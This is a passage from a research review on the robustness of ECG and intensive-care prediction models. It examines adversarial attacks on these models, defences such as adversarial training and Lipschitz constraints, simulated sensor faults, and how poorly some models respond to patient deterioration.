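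Han and colleagues computed a new perturbation for every tracing. *SCAR* instead searches for a single perturbation that works when added to anyone's ECG. Heartbeats vary too much between people for ten microvolts to be enough, so the method allows ten to twenty times as much: 0.1 millivolts in the limb leads and chest lead V1, and 0.2 millivolts in the other chest leads. It also keeps the perturbation below 15 Hz and smooths it over 50 milliseconds.

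The perturbation changed 82.5% of diagnoses on the PTB-XL network used to build it. On the same data, it changed 58.1% for a residual network (a convolutional design with shortcuts between layers) and 31.0% for a network that combines convolution with a transformer. On two other ECG collections, it changed 29.2% and 35.4%. An attacker without a copy of the model would therefore have been much less successful in most cases. The usual method for universal perturbations, with the same amplitude and filtering applied afterwards, changed 80.3% of diagnoses on the original network but only 16.6% on the residual one.

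The network classified the trace as a heart attack in 90.2% of the successful adversarial attacks, although the search did not target any particular class. The perturbation raises the ST segment, the part of the trace just after the main spike, and a raised ST segment is the classic sign of a major type of heart attack.

Whether this counts as a crafted input depends on whether the correct answer describes the patient's heart or the tracing. The heart has not changed, so the network is wrong about it. But the correct answer for the tracing may well have changed, because a cardiologist who read the altered version could see ST elevation too. Cardiologists usually regard an elevation of about 0.1 millivolts as significant in most leads, and about 0.2 in leads V2 and V3, which is close to what SCAR allows. If the answer describes the tracing, the network has read a forged ECG correctly, and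 a fraudster could get the same result without any computation by submitting another patient's ECG.

The second reading is more useful for judging a network. Han and colleagues had clinicians confirm that the class of each tracing was unchanged, so their 74% reflects failure by the network. *SCAR* reports that cardiologists found its changes consistent with plausible disease, which suggests that the class may have changed, but it does not say how many cardiologists or tracings were involved. Its 82.5% is therefore better evidence that ECGs can be forged than that the network makes errors a competent reader would avoid. The perturbation reportedly becomes invisible under a stricter limit of 5 Hz and would then qualify on either reading, but the paper gives no success rate for that version.

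A network trained to ignore a 0.2-millivolt rise in the ST segment will resist SCAR but may also miss real heart attacks.

### Sparse changes to hospital records

An attacker can hide a change to an ECG by making it tiny and spreading it over thousands of samples. Changes to a hospital record are harder to hide this way, because small, coordinated shifts in every blood test may make the record describe a different illness. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, looked for attacks that change as few values as possible.

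Their target was an LSTM that predicts death in hospital from the last 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. Each of the 37,559 series had 19 variables, 6 of them vital signs and 13 laboratory results, and 11.1% of the patients died. The network's AUROC was 0.909. For a record *X*, the attack looks for an altered record *X̃* that solves

minimise max{*Z*current(*X̃*) − *Z*opposite(*X̃*), −κ} + λ · Σ|*X̃* − *X*|

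*Z* stands for the network's raw scores, or logits, for the two classes, "survives" and "dies". The first term is the logit of the current prediction minus that of the opposite one. When this difference reaches 0, the prediction is about to flip, and with κ = 0 further changes cannot lower the term. The second term, an L1 penalty, adds λ for every unit of change. At each step the algorithm moves the values along the gradient, then shrinks every change by λ and sets any change smaller than λ to zero. A value changes only where the gradient is large enough to outweigh the penalty, so most of the record stays exactly as it was.

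Changing 3% of the entries, about 27 of 912, could flip the network's prediction from survival to death for more than half of the patients it had correctly predicted to survive. No entry changed by more than 0.15, on a scale where 0 is the variable's lowest value in the data and 1 is its highest. For example, if sodium values ranged from 128 to 148 millimoles per litre after outliers were removed, the largest change would be 3 millimoles per litre, which few doctors would question. Flipping a prediction from death to survival took larger changes.

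Sun and colleagues were interested mainly in measurement errors rather than attackers. They reasoned that the values an attack tends to change are the ones a hospital most needs to measure accurately. For each variable and hour, they multiplied the largest change made in any patient by the share of patients in whom the attack changed that entry, then added the products over the 48 hours. For false predictions of death, sodium scored highest (0.64), followed by carbon dioxide in arterial blood (0.61) and bicarbonate (0.57). For false predictions of survival, creatinine, a marker of kidney function, scored highest (1.95), followed by sodium (1.48) and lactate (0.72). Temperature came last or nearly last in both. Recent hours mattered more than early ones, as expected for a network that gradually loses information about earlier inputs. Sun and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use such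 scores to decide how often to repeat a test.

That suggestion goes beyond what the experiment supports, because the score shows where the network is sensitive, and a hospital would also need to know where errors occur. One unusual patient can determine the first factor in the product. Sun and colleagues filled the many hours without a laboratory result with the patient's own average. Many of the entries open to attack are therefore values that nobody measured, and a real error in one sodium test would also shift the filled-in values. Carbon dioxide, bicarbonate and acidity determine one another, but the objective allows the attack to change one without the other two, which can produce chemically inconsistent values.

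Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, attacked a different kind of record, the diagnosis and drug codes from a patient's successive hospital visits. A code is either present or absent, so the attack has to remove, add or replace whole codes. The victims were four neural networks that predict how long a patient will go without acute kidney injury, trained on records from one university medical centre. The attack is black-box and uses only the predicted times. It proceeds as follows:

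1. For each code in the record, measure how much the prediction moves if the code disappears, or if a related code joins it. Related codes belong to the same group in the official classification and often occur together with the original.
2. Weight each effect by how similar the record remains. A separate neural network measures the similarity.
3. Make the edits in order of their weighted effect, until the prediction has moved far enough or the similarity falls below 0.90.

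Damage is measured by the concordance index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The four models scored between 0.62 and 0.71 before the attack and between 0.06 and 0.08 after it, while random edits left them between 0.33 and 0.64.

An index near 0 means that the model ranks patients in almost exactly the reverse order. The attacker produces this by sorting the patients by when each actually developed kidney injury and pushing the predictions the opposite way, so the attack requires knowing the outcomes the models are meant to predict. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues reply that a hospital insider may already have a good idea of which patients are urgent. Even so, the figures describe a worst case. When the test included only patients who developed the injury, the index fell no further than 0.46 and 0.41 for two of the models, though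 it still fell to 0.06 for the other two.

The edits raise the same question as SCAR. The attack added a diagnosis of heart attack most often, in 12.4% of cases. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite evidence that a heart attack multiplies the risk of acute kidney injury by 2.6, so a model that shortens its predicted time after such an edit has responded sensibly to a false record. The similarity check, which did not involve clinicians, accepted the edit because it compares summaries made by a neural network trained to predict survival. The result shows that someone who can write false diagnoses into a record controls the prediction, which would also be true of a perfect model.

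### Defences and the attacks that test them

Adversarial training is the standard defence, but how much it reduces accuracy on unaltered recordings depends on the task. In Wiedeman and Wang's experiments, accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 83.4% on single-lead recordings. On 12-lead recordings with nine classes, it fell from 80.3% to 58.4%, which would rule the network out for clinical use even without an attack.

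Wiedeman and Wang looked for an alternative that required less computation. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same features, so an input that fools one often fools the rest of an ensemble. Their first remedy is decorrelation, which penalizes networks according to how well a linear regression can predict one network's internal features from another's. The second, Fourier partitioning, feeds different frequency bands to different networks. Training one network took nearly six hours, and decorrelation added about ten minutes.

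They also redefined a good outcome as either a correct prediction marked as certain or a wrong one marked as uncertain. The software can mark a prediction as uncertain if the networks in an ensemble disagree, and pass the tracing to a doctor. The table gives their results for the smooth attack on single-lead recordings, in per cent. The last column averages the share of good outcomes over all possible thresholds for "uncertain".

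| Ensemble | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, budget 10 | Accuracy, budget 50 | Good outcomes, budget 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 68.9 | 3.3 | 18.6 |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6 | 67.1 | 3.9 | 66.4 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4 | 79.5 | 59.2 | 61.0 |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1 | 77.4 | 62.4 | 59.8 |

Decorrelation with partitioning barely improves accuracy under attack. At an attack budget of 50, the ensemble is wrong about 96% of the time, much like an ordinary ensemble, but it usually flags its predictions as uncertain. This is useful if doctors are available to read the flagged tracings. The method also produces more false flags on some data, and good outcomes on unaltered 12-lead recordings fell from 77.9% to 71.5%. An attacker who knows about the uncertainty score could also search for inputs that the ensemble misclassifies with confidence,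 which is a harder test than searching for any misclassified input.

A second line of defence builds on the Lipschitz bounds described earlier. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, replaced the final layers of a residual network with units that compute

*u* = max over *j* of |*x*ⱼ − *w*ⱼ| + *b*

If no input to such a unit changes by more than 0.1, the output cannot change by more than 0.1, and the same holds for any stack of these units. The network also learns to damp internal channels that attacks tend to excite. But the bound on output changes covers only the final layers. The convolutional layers before them can still turn a small change in the ECG into a large change in the features, so the design does not certify the whole network, and its robustness has to be tested with attacks.

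Chen and colleagues adversarially trained their new network on single heartbeats from MIT-BIH, a standard set of arrhythmia recordings, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. Accuracy was 92.4% without an attack and 85.3% under projected gradient descent (PGD) at that budget. It fell to 53.3% at twice the budget and 23.2% at three times. The 91.03% reported in the abstract is a composite of accuracy with and without attacks, not the accuracy under any one attack. Most of the gain on that composite comes from adversarial training, which raised the new network's score from 53.0 to 91.0 and an ordinary residual network's from 56.8 to 68.8.

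The results on 12-lead recordings look even better, but they may reflect the weakness of PGD against this design more than the strength of the design. PGD with a budget of 0.01 left accuracy unchanged at 84.9%, and even with a budget of 0.1 accuracy was 74.7%. A related attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps cut accuracy to 61.3% with a budget of only 0.01. The momentum attack's inputs were also within PGD's reach, so PGD must have missed them. Under the smooth attack, accuracy rose slightly as the budget grew, to 86.4%, which means that this attack was not finding the worst case either. Wiedeman and Wang note that several early defences worked in the same way, by making the gradient uninformative, and were later defeated by better searches.

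Robustness also depends on which attack generates the training examples. In the tests reported in *SCAR*, a network trained on PGD examples kept its diagnosis in 90.2% of cases under SCAR attacks, while one trained on SCAR examples did so in only 3.0% of cases under PGD attacks. Training on both types preserved the 90.2% and gave an accuracy of 71.2% on unaltered tracings. Given what SCAR imitates, evaluations of the defended network should report how many real heart attacks it still detects.

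Some researchers try to detect altered inputs instead of classifying them correctly. The dissertation *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples* develops a detector for hospital records and another that checks whether different types of data about the same case agree. The second suits hospitals, where a forged blood test may contradict the nursing notes. All of these defences were designed for deliberate attacks and may not help against ordinary noise.

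### Access, motive and evidence of real attacks

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of motives for attacks. Its experiments used medical images, not time series. White-box attacks reduced the accuracy of three classifiers, for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions, to 0%. The paper's argument about financial motives applies equally to ECGs. American insurers pay by diagnosis and procedure, and some providers already choose the codes that pay most, a practice known as upcoding. One estimate put the cost of medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. If insurers start requiring an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before they pay, providers will have a reason to manipulate its input. An insurer might want the algorithm to miss a diagnosis, to avoid paying for treatment. A company testing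 a drug might want its trial to show a better response.

Finlayson and colleagues also explain why a fraudster might prefer subtly perturbing a scan to substituting another patient's. Medical images are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so software could detect that a scan belongs to someone else or has been submitted before. A perturbed image still matches the right patient. If the fraudster alters only borderline cases, even an expert reviewer will struggle to prove anything is wrong. The argument is good, but it concerns a future in which algorithms decide on payment, and Finlayson and colleagues present their scenarios as hypothetical.

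Ono and colleagues tested how well attacks on an ECG classifier work outside simulation. They designed short perturbations to work on any heartbeat and at any position within it, because an attacker cannot compute a new one for each beat in real time. In simulation, one version made the network falsely detect a premature beat from the upper chambers of the heart in 65.4% of cases, and another made it falsely detect one from the lower chambers in 56.2%. They then added the perturbations to the signal from a sensor on a healthy volunteer. Out of 40 attempts in two minutes, about 5 succeeded with the first version and 3 with the second. With no attack, the classifier had already misread about 12 of the volunteer's 150 normal beats, which is more errors than the attack added.

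The perturbations were also plainly visible, and Ono and colleagues concede that a specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious. They conclude that a successful attacker would need both physical access to the equipment and inside knowledge of the model, and that hospital staff are the best fit. Patients have access to a wearable device but seldom to the model, a manufacturer has more access than anyone, and an insurer would need an accomplice. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reports that Han and colleagues likewise acknowledged that a hacker would find it difficult to repeat their experiment on data from a real device.

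These papers describe experiments and scenarios, but no documented attack on a clinical model in use. This is weak evidence of safety, since a good attack would leave little trace and few hospitals look for one. A stronger reason to doubt that such attacks are common is that anyone with enough access to alter a signal unnoticed can usually alter the diagnosis, bill or record directly, with less skill. Altering signals would become more attractive to attackers if software took over decisions that people now check.

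Software may also alter an ECG for legitimate reasons, such as embedding a watermark to prove where it came from. *ECGGuard* (2026) points out that a learned watermark is itself a structured perturbation spread across the signal. It can change a classifier's output even when the usual measures of signal quality are excellent. Developers of a watermark therefore have to test it on the classifiers that will read the ECG, and on rare arrhythmias in particular.

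The most practical protection against tampering works outside the neural network. Finlayson and colleagues propose that a device store a hash of each recording as soon as it makes one. A hash is a short code computed from the data. It changes if any value changes, so a later check reveals even a small alteration. The method cannot detect interference that happens before the recording exists, as in the experiment by Ono and colleagues. Hashing each recording separately also would not stop the attack in *ConformalShift* (2026), which targets a monitor that adjusts its alarm thresholds as it receives delayed feedback on which of its earlier predictions were right. The attack distorts the thresholds by changing only the order in which events reach the monitor, leaving every heartbeat intact. To prevent this, the hospital would have to authenticate the order of events as well as the signals.

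## Tests with simulated faults and simulated deterioration

Researchers also test trained models with simulated versions of real sensor faults, such as a loose electrode, which, unlike adversarial changes, are not chosen to do the most damage. They add a fault of known type and size to recordings the model has not seen, leave the correct labels and the model's weights unchanged, and measure how far performance drops. Because nothing else changes, they know what caused the drop, which is rarely the case when a model moves to a new hospital. The weakness of this method is that the experimenter decides what the fault looks like.

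A related kind of test simulates a change in the patient. The correct answer then changes too, and the prediction ought to follow it.

### Noise, baseline wander and missing leads

Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, filtered 2,678 ECGs that showed atrial fibrillation, ST depression (a lowered ST segment) or a normal heart, then added noise recorded from people. The noise consisted of stretches of baseline wander (a slow drift of the whole trace), electrode movement and motion artefact. The ECG signal was about 3 to 10 times as powerful as the combined noise. They converted each trace into one of two kinds of image, a scalogram or an attractor, and classified it with a convolutional network first trained on photographs. A scalogram shows the strength of each frequency over time, while an attractor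 shows the shape of the heartbeat but leaves out its rate.

The score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

On clean recordings, F1 averaged over the three classes was 0.79 for scalograms and 0.70 for attractors. Baseline wander lowered it by less than 0.04. Motion artefact and electrode movement lowered it by about 0.1 for scalograms and nearly 0.2 for attractors. Scores for normal recordings fell most. A network trained on noisy recordings lost less than 0.05 when it classified clean ones. Venton and colleagues recommend training on noisy data when the filtering of future recordings is unknown.

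Five years later, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested ten networks on three ECG collections and found wander to be by far the most damaging fault. They first scaled every lead to a standard deviation of 1, then added one of these faults:

- independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on all 12 leads, to imitate poor electrode contact;
- a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 and a frequency of 0.2 Hz, identical on all leads, to imitate the drift that breathing causes;
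- zeros in place of two randomly chosen leads, to imitate disconnected electrodes.

They kept the decision thresholds they had tuned on clean recordings, as a hospital would if it were unaware of the fault. The table shows F1 scores on PTB-XL, averaged over the diagnoses, for eight of the ten networks.

| Network | No fault | Noise | Wander | Two leads missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.521 | 0.673 |
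| Residual network | 0.722 | 0.718 | 0.304 | 0.631 |
| Fully convolutional network | 0.719 | 0.718 | 0.276 | 0.621 |
| ECGFounder | 0.712 | 0.679 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Transformer | 0.703 | 0.702 | 0.460 | 0.662 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| HeartLang | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.218 | 0.552 |
| SimCLR | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.566 | 0.636 |

Without a fault, all ten scores lie within 0.05 of each other, and noise hardly changes most of them. Under baseline wander (a drifting baseline), they spread from 0.218 to 0.665 and the order changes. The residual network drops from second place to eighth. The masked autoencoder rises from eighth to second and SimCLR from last to third; both are pretrained on ECGs without diagnoses before they are trained to classify. ECGFounder, a foundation model (a large network pretrained for many uses) trained on over ten million recordings, ranks first.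 Comparing these networks on clean recordings therefore reveals almost nothing about how well they handle baseline wander.

The new ranking does not hold in every case. On the Georgia collection, the masked autoencoder fell to 0.384 under wander, well below the transformer's 0.488. Scores also varied considerably between training runs of the same design.

The two studies' results for wander differ partly because they used different amounts of it. In the 2026 test the signal was only twice as powerful as the wander. Venton and colleagues set the combined strength of their three disturbances, so the wander alone was usually weaker than that total. Their attractor pictures also remove wander by design, and some of their recordings were too short to contain much of it. The 2026 test used weaker random noise than they did, with a signal 25 times as powerful as the noise, so its good results against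 noise are less impressive.

In normal use, most of these networks would never receive the wander that made them fail. The standard processing in the *TRACE* experiments removes everything below 0.5 Hz, and Jia and colleagues added the 0.2 Hz wave after that step. The result therefore applies to a network whose filter is missing or set differently, which can happen. Venton and colleagues, for example, set their high-pass filter at 0.05 Hz and removed wander in a separate step. They also warn that such processing may alter the ST segment, which gives hospitals a reason to filter less.

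The missing-lead test is less realistic because an ECG machine calculates several leads from each electrode. A disconnected arm electrode therefore disturbs many leads at once and seldom sets just two to zero. Portable devices may record only one or two leads, a larger change that *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer* (2026) examines.

TRACE compresses each ECG into 32 numbers in three groups, for blood supply, heart structure and electrical conduction. Each diagnosis of disease depends on only one group. Jia and colleagues attribute TRACE's resistance to this design, which should confine damage to one group. None of the ten networks tested was a version of TRACE without the groups, so the test can't confirm this explanation. Wander on all 12 leads can also affect every group, and under wander the plain transformer did better than TRACE on two of the three collections.

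A more direct remedy, for faults the developer anticipates, is to include them in training. During pretraining, *BenchECG and xECG* (2025) swaps the part of each recording below 0.5 Hz with that of another, so the network trains on the same heartbeats with many different baselines. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) train on noisy recordings and on recordings with leads removed, and report first or second place under every condition they tested on PTB-XL.

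### Patients who are plainly getting worse

A model can also fail by reacting too little. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They started from the records of five MIMIC-III patients who had survived with healthy vital signs. In each record they replaced the readings for one vital sign with 48 hourly values around a chosen level, left everything else unchanged, and repeated this for every level between the lowest and highest in the database. In other cases they changed two or six vital signs together. A model should predict a high risk of death for a patient whose readings stay in a dangerous range for two days.

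The software also generated a second set of cases, in which healthy patients gradually deteriorated. It started with the readings of three more survivors and changed them step by step along the gradient of an LSTM's loss. In nine of the 12 cases, one vital sign worsened: blood pressure fell, breathing rate rose or temperature fell. In the other three, oxygen saturation, temperature and diastolic blood pressure all worsened. Two doctors reviewed the 12 cases and agreed that each should be rated high risk.

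The table shows how often three models gave one. The channel-wise LSTM processes each variable separately before combining them.

| Model | One vital sign in a dangerous range | Several in a dangerous range | Gradual deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

The three models together raised 16 of 36 possible alerts (44%) for the 12 deteriorating patients. The LSTM raised the most, partly because the software simulated deterioration by following the directions in which the LSTM reacts most. It still missed four of the nine patients with one worsening sign, and the average risks in the cases it caught were 0.22 or 0.23, at or barely above the alert threshold of 0.22.

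The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of death of only 0.01 to 0.08 for patients colder than 34 °C. It also predicted almost no risk for 15 combinations of scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, that indicate severe brain injury, but a risk of 0.58 for one that indicates moderate injury. Logistic regression did better on this scale, predicting a risk of at least 0.3 for every severe injury. Its structure is a problem for vital signs, however, because its score can only rise or only fall as a summary value increases, whereas both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous. When all six vital signs were critically high, its predicted risk went down in every case.

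A transformer responded more than the LSTM and recognised both very low and very high blood pressure, but it missed very slow breathing and high fever. Among the tree models, random forests reacted to most vital signs, while two types of boosted trees barely reacted. Pias and colleagues also retrained the LSTM with added synthetic cases of patients who died, or with more weight on real deaths, but it improved little.

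How much these results count against the models depends on what a mortality model should estimate. Such a model learns how often patients with similar readings died in intensive care, where staff treat low blood sugar within minutes. A low predicted risk after low blood sugar may therefore accurately reflect the records. It would still mislead a nurse who uses the score to judge how urgently a patient needs help, and Pias and colleagues present the models as a way to warn staff of that need.

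The test cases are also unusual. A patient who breathes at an extreme rate for two days while every other reading stays healthy may never have existed. By one measure of distance, the cases with several abnormal signs were about 2.7 times as far from the training data as ordinary test patients (33.4 against 12.4). The study includes 177,507 artificial intensive-care cases, but nearly all come from five people, and doctors reviewed only 18. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how many real patients a model would miss. The flat responses are harder to dismiss, because a model that ignores a body temperature below 34 °C is flawed however rare such patients are.

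### Too much and too little sensitivity in the same model

Pias and colleagues measure what they call responsiveness, which is whether a model's prediction changes when the patient's state does. They contrast it with robustness, which is whether the prediction stays the same when the change is irrelevant. A single network can fail in both ways. Sun and colleagues attacked an LSTM trained on MIMIC-III, and small edits to 3% of a record often switched its prediction from survival to death. The LSTM that Pias and colleagues tested, also trained on MIMIC-III, did not respond to large changes in vital signs.

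A model can react strongly to a small adversarial change and still miss a large deterioration. Suppose a linear score adds up 100 readings, half with a weight of +0.1 and half with −0.1. An attacker who raises each positively weighted reading by 0.1 and lowers each of the others by 0.1 increases the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0. If the patient instead becomes very ill and every reading rises by 2, twenty times as much, the positive and negative terms cancel and the score does not change. An attacker can choose changes that move the score, but physiology determines how a sick patient's readings change, and the score may barely respond to those changes.

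Defences against attacks could make this worse. Suppose a Lipschitz bound limits the change in predicted risk to 0.05 for each standard deviation of change in blood pressure. If a patient starts at a risk of 0.02 and their blood pressure falls by three standard deviations, the predicted risk can rise to at most 0.17, which is below the alert threshold of 0.22. Pias and colleagues warn of this effect but did not train such a model. Their warning applies to bounds that limit the response to all input changes equally. A defence that damped only the response to implausible combinations of changes need not weaken the response to a real fall in blood pressure.

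Pias and colleagues propose simple rules that catch obviously ill patients before their data reaches the model. Hospitals could add these rules without retraining anything, although the researchers expect writing good ones for time series to take a lot of manual work.

### Whether resistance to attacks carries over

It is unclear whether training a network against attacks also protects it from ordinary faults and new hospitals. One reason for doubt is the difference in size between attacks and faults. The smooth attack of Han and colleagues changes each sample by at most 10 microvolts. The standard deviation of an ECG lead is usually around 100 to 200 microvolts, so the wander in the 2026 test was 10 to 20 times as large. However, attacks on ECG networks do the most damage with slow changes, and wander is a slow change, so a network that has learned to discount slow changes might resist both.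 The *TRACE* experiments do not settle this because none of the networks trained under their common recipe had adversarial training.

Protection does not always carry over even from one attack to another, as the defence tests in *SCAR* showed.

Random noise is the easiest test of whether robustness to chosen perturbations carries over to other kinds. Belkhouja and colleagues trained convolutional networks against worst-case changes measured by the global alignment kernel, a method called RO-TS, and tested them with two gradient attacks and with Gaussian noise. On most of the datasets, RO-TS networks were more accurate under both the attacks and the noise than networks with ordinary adversarial training. They also mostly beat networks trained to give similar outputs for an input and a noisy copy of it. Two of the nine datasets listed contain ECGs, and the others include hand movements and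 racket sports. Some of the robustness to chosen perturbations therefore carried over to random ones. But Gaussian noise appears to be a mild substitute for natural variation. In the *TRACE* table, the residual network lost 0.004 under noise and 0.418 under wander.

Venton and colleagues suggest that their pictures of the ECG might reduce the effect of attacks as well as noise, because they expect changes too small to see to have little effect on the pictures. They did not test this. An attacker with access to the model could include the conversion into a scalogram in the gradient calculation and search for changes that survive it.

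In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training to make up for a shortage of data when training a residual network to recognise a weakly pumping heart from children's ECGs. Their method encodes a recording as a compact set of numbers, perturbs those numbers to raise the network's loss, and decodes the result, which keeps the altered ECG closer to something a heart could produce. In each round, it alters only the 30% of recordings about which the network is least certain.

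With all 124,265 training recordings, the method made little difference. With a tenth of them, it helped most for children with pacemakers, whose ECGs look unusual and make up about 2% of the data. For severe weakness in this group, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67, close to the 0.69 of an ordinary network trained on all the recordings. Perturbing the raw signal instead gave 0.63. Yang and colleagues show that realistic altered recordings can partly replace missing data, which is useful to a small hospital. But the training and test recordings came from the same children's hospital, and the study tested neither an attack nor a second site, so it provides little evidence that the benefit would carry over to either.

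In *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested a mild natural shift. They divided MIMIC-III patients by sex and by age, trained logistic regression on one group, and adjusted it with data from the other. Across three prediction tasks and four directions of transfer, adding adversarial examples to the first stage of training improved the final result in 11 of 12 cases. Without any adjustment, adding these examples raised the AUROC of a mortality model trained on men and tested on women from 0.799 to 0.828.

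There is a simpler explanation than resistance to attacks. For a linear score with weights θ, the worst change of up to ε in every input lowers the score of the correct answer by exactly

ε · (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … )

Training on such changes therefore penalises large weights, much as the standard remedy for overfitting does. Yu and colleagues had removed the usual penalty on large weights from their models, which slightly lowered performance, so the adversarial examples may have restored a similar penalty. They note the connection themselves, reporting that for one group the weights after adversarial training closely resembled those of a model with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights. Adversarial training also helped when the model was trained and tested on men, where there was no shift to overcome. The model trained on men had already done slightly better on women than the one trained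 on women, so in that case the shift had done little harm. Yu and colleagues also reported the best of several settings for each comparison, which makes the method look better than it is, and they did not test the models against adversarial attacks.

Few studies seem to measure both kinds of robustness on the same clinical network. The most direct comparison is in *CPR*, by Jia and Liao, who also worked on *TRACE*. Its title refers to distribution shifts, but its main experiment uses the smooth attack. The network has two encoders, one for the waves of the heartbeat and one for the background between them. Training penalises any change in the first encoder's output when the background comes from a different recording, or when a one-step attack alters the signal. If this worked as intended, the network should also be more robust to unfamiliar equipment.

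Jia and Liao tested this in a smaller experiment. They trained the network on PTB-XL and then used it, without adjustment, on Chapman-Shaoxing, a separate collection with more than 10,000 patients. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Network | PTB-XL | PTB-XL, attacked | Chapman-Shaoxing | Chapman-Shaoxing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.392 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 | 0.541 | 0.437 |

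The ordinary network's score fell by about the same amount on the new collection (0.250) as under attack (0.264). CPR recovered 0.100 of the loss from the attack but none of the loss from the new collection, where it scored slightly lower than the ordinary network without an attack and higher only under attack.

This is evidence against carry-over, but it comes from one defence and one pair of collections. Part of the fall in F1 may reflect differences in how common each diagnosis is or how cardiologists labelled it, which changing how the network processes the signal would not fix. The strongest defence in the main experiment was ordinary adversarial training on the smooth attack, which scored 0.712 under attack and 0.795 without it. Jia and Liao do not report how that network performed on Chapman-Shaoxing.

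*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a design that would also suit ECGs. Its premise is that features that tiny, deliberately chosen changes can disrupt may still hold up under other shifts. It compares ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and networks trained only on these fragile features. It tests all three on the same ordinary corruptions, such as blur, noise and altered contrast, and separately checks with a strong attack that the adversarially trained networks are more robust. For ECGs, the corruptions would be baseline wander, motion artefact and missing electrodes, at strengths measured on real devices.

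## Real cases selected for difficulty

Researchers can select real recordings that are hard to classify, rather than altering recordings as attacks and simulated faults do. In *Curating Naturally Adversarial Datasets for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pugh, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) propose a way to select such cases from unlabelled records. They call these cases natural adversarial examples.

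One objection to the usual attack experiments is that an attack needs correctly labelled data to start from, and labelling medical data is slow and expensive. Another is that altered records seldom resemble the difficult cases seen in hospitals, and that small perturbations usually make medical data invalid. The claim about invalid data is too broad, since clinicians judged that almost all the ECGs altered by the smooth attack of Han and colleagues still belonged to their original class.

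Pugh and colleagues conclude that resistance to crafted inputs may not carry over to hard real cases, but they did not test any model on both. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue nearly the opposite for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that errors on crafted inputs and errors under random noise have the same cause, so reducing one should reduce the other. But their evidence concerns artificial noise, and a real case can be difficult without being noisy.

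### Other meanings of the term

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues selected unmodified photographs by adversarial filtration, which removes examples that a model can classify by simple shortcuts. On one of the resulting datasets, DenseNet-121, a standard network, was about 2% accurate. The photographs also caused errors in networks that were not used to select them.

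*Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) defines the set formally as

*A* = {*x* ∈ *S* : *O*(*x*) ≠ *F*(*x*)}

where *S* contains all realistic images, *O*(*x*) is the true label and *F*(*x*) is the classifier's answer. Every ordinary mistake then counts, and each classifier has its own set. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) is stricter and counts a misclassified image only if an imperceptible change would correct the answer. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the term for realistic examples produced by a neural network, which are not real cases at all.

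Pugh and colleagues judge difficulty by how uncertain the correct label is, without reference to any classifier, so the same ranking can be used to test many models. However, a case that is hard to label by the chosen method may be easy for a network that takes the whole waveform as input, or the reverse.

They decided against adversarial filtration because they thought medical time series generally lack the shortcuts it removes. That is doubtful for hospital records, in which the hour of a blood test can predict survival better than its result. A better reason to avoid filtration is that it needs true labels. *MagNet* (2017), which describes a defence for image classifiers, excluded natural errors from its definition of adversarial examples partly because finding them would require people to collect and label huge numbers of images.

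### From clinicians' rules to a ranking

The main application is the bedside monitor, which sounds an alarm when a vital sign leaves its set range. Many alarms need no response, and staff who hear too many react slowly to the important ones. A classifier could silence the alarms that staff can safely ignore, called suppressible alarms, but the hospital would first need to know that the classifier lets the others through.

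The method relies on labelling functions, simple expert-written rules that label some examples and abstain on the rest. For *Evaluating Alarm Classifiers with High-confidence Data Programming*, Pugh, Ruchkin and colleagues (2022) based their rules for alarms on two one-hour interviews with two paediatricians, who gave them 18 guidelines. The data were detailed enough to implement 12. According to one guideline, an alarm is probably not suppressible if the heart rate stays above a threshold for longer than a certain time. According to another, it probably is suppressible if the ECG and the pulse oximeter, a sensor that also measures blood oxygen, give very different heart rates. By varying the thresholds and durations, the researchers turned the 12 guidelines into 62 functions, of which 40 can assign only the label "suppressible" and 22 only "not suppressible".

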